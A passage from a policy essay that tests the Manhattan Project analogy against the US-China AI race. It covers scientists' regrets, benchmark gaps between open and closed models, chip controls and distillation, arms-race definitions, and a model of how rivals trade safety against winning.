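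In a 1985 essay, part of which the museum has published as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explained why other scientists stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view, all of these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and most of their colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

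None of these reasons depended on a false belief about Germany. But secrecy made it harder for doubters to act together. The security chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying. He conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

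His case is relevant to Belfield's advice that experts should not give up their power. Rohin Shah, commenting on the original post, objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal because their beliefs were mistaken. He asked what it would look like for a scientist not to give up power. In reply, Belfield discussed both leaving and refusing to campaign, and he thought scientists had yielded too easily in 1945 over how the government used the bomb. He added that Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost the argument and then worked on it anyway.

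Shah's objection is right about the beginning of the project, when a few scientists had great influence because officials depended on them to learn that a bomb was possible. The German case also supports this. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German programme, because without one officials had no basis for committing large resources. That does not necessarily mean German scientists refused to write one. After the war Heisenberg and Weizsäcker claimed that they had tried to prevent all nuclear weapons, but Walker finds that their wartime conduct does not support this. By late 1944, however, one physicist's departure made no visible difference to the Manhattan Project. Scientists who want to stop a sprint by refusing to take part probably have to refuse early or in large numbers.

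Rotblat was unsure he had learned enough himself. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### What Einstein and Szilard regretted

Belfield and Ruhl name Einstein and Szilard among the participants who came to see their part in the bomb as their greatest mistake. This is close to the truth for Einstein, although his part was signing the letter to Roosevelt and he never worked on the Manhattan Project. In 1947 he said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger", as JNS reports. In November 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" in his life, according to the Raab Collection, a dealer in historical documents.

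According to Pauling's record of the conversation, Einstein also saw some justification in the danger that the Germans would make such bombs. Einstein defended his letter in a signed statement that the dealer later sold. He also wrote to the Japanese philosopher Seiei Shinohara that force was appropriate against an enemy set on destroying him and his people, according to Popular Science's *Einstein’s letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction*. He regretted how things had turned out but did not think the fear of a German bomb had been foolish.

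The claim looks like an error for Szilard, who did work on the project. Belfield's original post attributed the phrase to Einstein and Ellsberg, not to him. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard said he told Fermi after the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". But he also said that something had to be done in case the Germans got the bomb first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he later conceded that it was far better for America to have developed the bomb before Germany or Russia.

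In 1945, Szilard opposed the use of the bomb. He and about 70 other scientists petitioned the president not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. Wellerstein thinks such opposition looks like a change of heart only because the project's goals had shifted. Szilard had already warned in September 1942 that the bomb might still bring disaster if the Allies built it first and won the war but then lost the peace.

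### Whether the bomb came early

Belfield suggests in his post that the sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by "perhaps a decade", an estimate that the article omits. He points out that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all held back from a full programme during the war because of the cost and time involved. The American programme employed some 485,000 people in total, and by the end of the war its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using close to 1 percent of the country's electricity. A peacetime government would have found that hard to justify. The outcome also depended on a few individuals. Army intelligence advised against employing Szilard and Fermi on secret work, and according to The New York Review of Books, following this advice would at least have delayed the atomic age.

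But the basic physics was widely known, and French scientists had filed a patent on an atomic explosive as early as May 1939. After the war, rivalry with the Soviet Union would have given the United States a new reason to build a bomb, and the United States later paid for a large missile force based on poor evidence. A delay of several years is plausible, but a ten-year delay is a guess. Belfield also speculates that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, the prospects for international control might have been much better. However, the delay might also have let Stalin's government get the bomb first.

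The claim about espionage is stronger. Soviet spies could not have stolen designs that did not exist, and Fuchs, who had surveyed the German journals with Peierls, later passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow from Los Alamos. The effort to beat Germany, which was not racing, therefore helped the Soviet Union catch up. It is harder to establish how many years this saved, and Belfield gives no figure.

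After overestimating Germany's progress, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's. Belfield mentions a US estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, and as late as July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Analysts did not yet know how much it had learned from its spies, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, did not confess until January 1950.

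## The claimed AI gap between the United States and China

Belfield and Ruhl gave a general reason to distrust claims about a rival's technology, along with some evidence about China. They took the general reason from a 2020 essay by Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, in *Policy Roundtable*, a collection that Horowitz, Kahn, Ruhl and others introduced. Cummings observed that a navy can prove its strength by sending ships to foreign ports, while claims about software are much harder to check. Even at a live demonstration, onlookers may not know whether a machine or a hidden team of people is doing the work. Some technology companies had already had employees pretend to be calendar-scheduling chatbots. A state could bluff in the same way, as Khrushchev did about missiles, and its rivals might spend heavily to match something that did not exist.

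Cummings also thought AI was too unreliable for the confusion of war, and she asked whether China was really ahead or had only staged good demonstrations. Her doubts about the technology have held up poorly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the American model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person around twelve hours. Her point about verifying China's lead does not depend on AI being weak.

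### The evidence of 2022

Belfield and Ruhl claimed that the United States and its allies "continue to dominate" in chips, high-impact research and talent, and gave one figure in support. They wrote that more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay after graduating, and did. The figure matches research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University policy centre, on Chinese nationals with American doctorates in science and engineering generally.

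AI researchers seem to behave similarly. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there. The stay-rate statistic was sound, but it counted only people who had gone to America, so it was a poor measure of how many good researchers China could train at home. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work.

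Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that China published the most AI papers, while American institutions produced the most papers among the hundred most cited. The United States therefore leads in highly cited research, though "dominate" is a strong word for that lead.

The claim about chips has held up best. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad without importing them. The new rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One laboratory, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed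 sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

But a lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead in models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train as Kimi K2.5, but labels the estimate speculative.

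### How close Chinese models are

People who say the United States and China are in an AI race may mean that Chinese models are close to American ones, that Beijing is making a crash effort to reach AGI, that the two militaries are in an arms race, or that companies are racing each other. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Most independent measures of how close the two countries are compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is only a rough proxy for comparing the countries, but the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that each kind of model can complete. *How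 far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, task length | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, best Chinese model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

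These figures change considerably over time. The Chinese model in Raschka's comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The trend is unclear. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the average lag on Epoch AI's index has grown from three months to four.

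China is close to the United States in AI, much closer than the 2022 article might lead a reader to expect. But it is not ahead on any of these measures, so a warning of an "AI gap" in China's favour would still be wrong.

In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

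The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much of the narrowing it explains. Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for computing power. If Washington is right, though, the case for an American sprint is weaker in one respect, because a rival that learns from American models would also learn from the better ones the sprint produced, much as Soviet spies learned from the Manhattan Project. Prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

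### What can be checked and what stays hidden

Downloadable weights remove much of the reason for Cummings's worry about fakery. Anyone can run the model on their own machines and test it with questions its developer has never seen, and no hidden team can supply the answers. But a developer can still train a model to do well on well-known tests. Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that public ones may understate the lag by perhaps four months.

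A released model shows only the minimum its maker can do. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Some Chinese companies also keep their best weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. Cummings feared that a state would exaggerate its strength. Open weights make that harder, but they don't prevent a state from hiding its strength, which would have been the greater danger if Germany had really been building a bomb.

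Like Cummings, Paul Scharre has said that military software is hard to judge. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that a government can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but cannot easily find out whose drone-swarm software is better without fighting. Observers also cannot infer a government's intentions from model scores.

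### Whether Beijing is sprinting

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Neither plan sets up a crash programme for AGI. The government documents that Reuters reviewed similarly encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing.

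Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET are more worried. They think Western observers focus too much on large language models and overlook state-backed Chinese work on other routes to AGI, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Leaders of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also named AGI as a goal, though this does not amount to a national programme.

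Belfield's test for a sprint is whether leading researchers stop publishing. Chinese laboratories still release papers and weights, which suggests that China is not in a crash effort to build AGI for now. Moonshot's reliance on rented foreign chips also suggests this, since a government in such an effort would probably not leave one of its best laboratories so exposed unless it had no more chips to give. A secret project is still possible, but the evidence better supports the view that Beijing wants to lead in AI and is spending heavily on it, without having started a Manhattan Project for AGI.

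### Whether there is a military arms race

Scharre has argued since 2021 that there is no AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he adopts the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more rivals raise their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre still put the share at about 1 percent and said, "That's not even a priority."

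AI spending would have had to rise about fifteenfold in one year, from $5 billion, to add 10 percent to a $700 billion budget, so by Wallace's definition Scharre was clearly right about 2020. However, a small share does not prove slow growth, and the later figure comes from work that was already a couple of years old. The definition is also less useful for assessing a technology that private companies develop and armies then buy.

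Scharre thinks the two countries are competing to put AI to use. If the US military is five to ten years behind the best available AI, a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories hardly matters. Cyberwarfare may be an exception, because he expects AI to spread fastest there.

Scharre warns of a security dilemma in which each side automates to keep up with the other's speed, until people can no longer control the fighting. Belief in a race may also lead militaries to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

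### Companies and the scale of a sprint

AI companies are racing each other. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised to pause development if its safety measures did not keep pace, but dropped the promise in 2026. *The AI Race* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Those competitors include other American companies, so even a perfect understanding of China would not remove the pressure to race.

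Private spending has also passed 0.4 percent of GDP, Belfield's yardstick for a sprint. In the United States, that threshold rose from $84 billion a year in 2022 to about $120 billion in 2025, when GDP was around $30 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres for AI. Bank of America forecast $84–98 billion of AI investment in China that year, slightly more than 0.4 percent of China's GDP. The government's share, about $56 billion, would be below that level.

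These totals include ordinary cloud computing and products unrelated to AGI, so they overstate the effort to build it. Still, the American build-up has reached the scale of the sprint Belfield imagined. He pictured experts starting a sprint by persuading a government, as Szilard and Einstein had, but the build-up grew through investors and customers, without anyone first having to establish what China was doing. His advice to check before calling for a sprint came too late for this one, although it still applies to a government deciding whether to add public money or remove safeguards.

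### Race claims in American policy

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the Manhattan Project-style programme in November 2024. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and tighter chip controls. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and is not a programme to build AGI. In 2026 the government publicly accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation and then imposed the November chip rule. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated banning open weights and decided against it.

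The Action Plan includes something like Belfield and Ruhl's remedy, an instruction for a Commerce Department centre to evaluate foreign AI systems. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones. A government that constantly talks of a race can therefore still assess its rival soberly.

The case for competing hard is serious. Scharre points out that Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while output per person in Russia, which industrialised late, grew by 7 percent. By 1914 Europeans controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. If AI matters as much as industry did, a lasting lead for an authoritarian government could greatly harm everyone else, and China is close enough to take such a lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah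 Kreps also argues for a faster and more transparent race. She thinks it would shorten the most dangerous period, the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous because rivals under pressure cut corners on safety and security. He says companies are already doing this. Karl Mueller adds that a government might attack a rival's AI projects merely because it feared what they would soon make possible. James Fearon questions the benefits of winning, arguing that even AGI could not reliably destroy a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike, so a country that finished second could still deter an invasion.

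Kreps's proposal requires a transparent race, but competition gives governments and companies reasons for secrecy. Brundage and Fearon together make the stronger case against an all-out sprint, because haste adds danger and finishing second may be survivable. Their case still allows the United States to compete, including through policies such as chip controls that slow a rival without making American laboratories less careful.

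### What better intelligence would do

Belfield and Ruhl assume that accurate information about a rival reduces the danger, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that this is only sometimes true. They model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner's technology works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise a disaster hits both states.

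A state that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose. The last parameter, *m*, is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

Suppose the two states learn that they are equally capable. Each has a one-half chance of winning, so adding a little safety gains it 1/2 per unit. Adding safety also lowers its chance of winning by *m*/4 per unit, and losing instead of winning leaves it worse off by *ηs*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = 2/(*mη*), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster at that level when enmity is at its highest, *η* = 1, and compares it with a case in which one state is ahead by exactly the amount that full safety would set it back.

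| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of disaster, equal rivals | Chance of disaster, one clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 | 80 percent | 18 percent |

A clear leader can take full or nearly full safety precautions and will probably still win, but equal rivals cut back on safety to get ahead. Learning the truth can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states that know each other's capabilities run less risk on average than states that know only their own, except when decisiveness is high.

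An accurate assessment of AI puts China a few months behind the United States, which complicates the article's advice. If such a lead hardly matters, as Scharre thinks is true for most military uses, the finding is harmless. But if the first state to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, the finding could push both sides to cut back on safety. Accurate information still helps a country that wrongly believes a distant rival is close.

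Even firm proof that China was sprinting would not justify an unsafe American sprint. The earlier bomb example assumed that sprinting removed the danger, but a state that wins an AI race with *s* at 0.5 still has a 50% chance of disaster.

Lowering enmity also reduces the risk of disaster in the model. With *m* at 4, halving *η* to 0.5 lets equal rivals choose full safety, and the risk falls to zero. Agreements that make losing less frightening could therefore reduce risk in a way that intelligence cannot.

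### Moves towards agreement

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The summit brought no major breakthroughs, and China's one-page statement gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

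The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The new chip limits had come three days before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw them as one of the tests of the two countries' improved relations.

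Any stricter agreement will be difficult to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, to make military systems recognisable. An incident channel would require much less disclosure, because one government could tell the other that a dangerous event was an accident without either revealing how good its models are.
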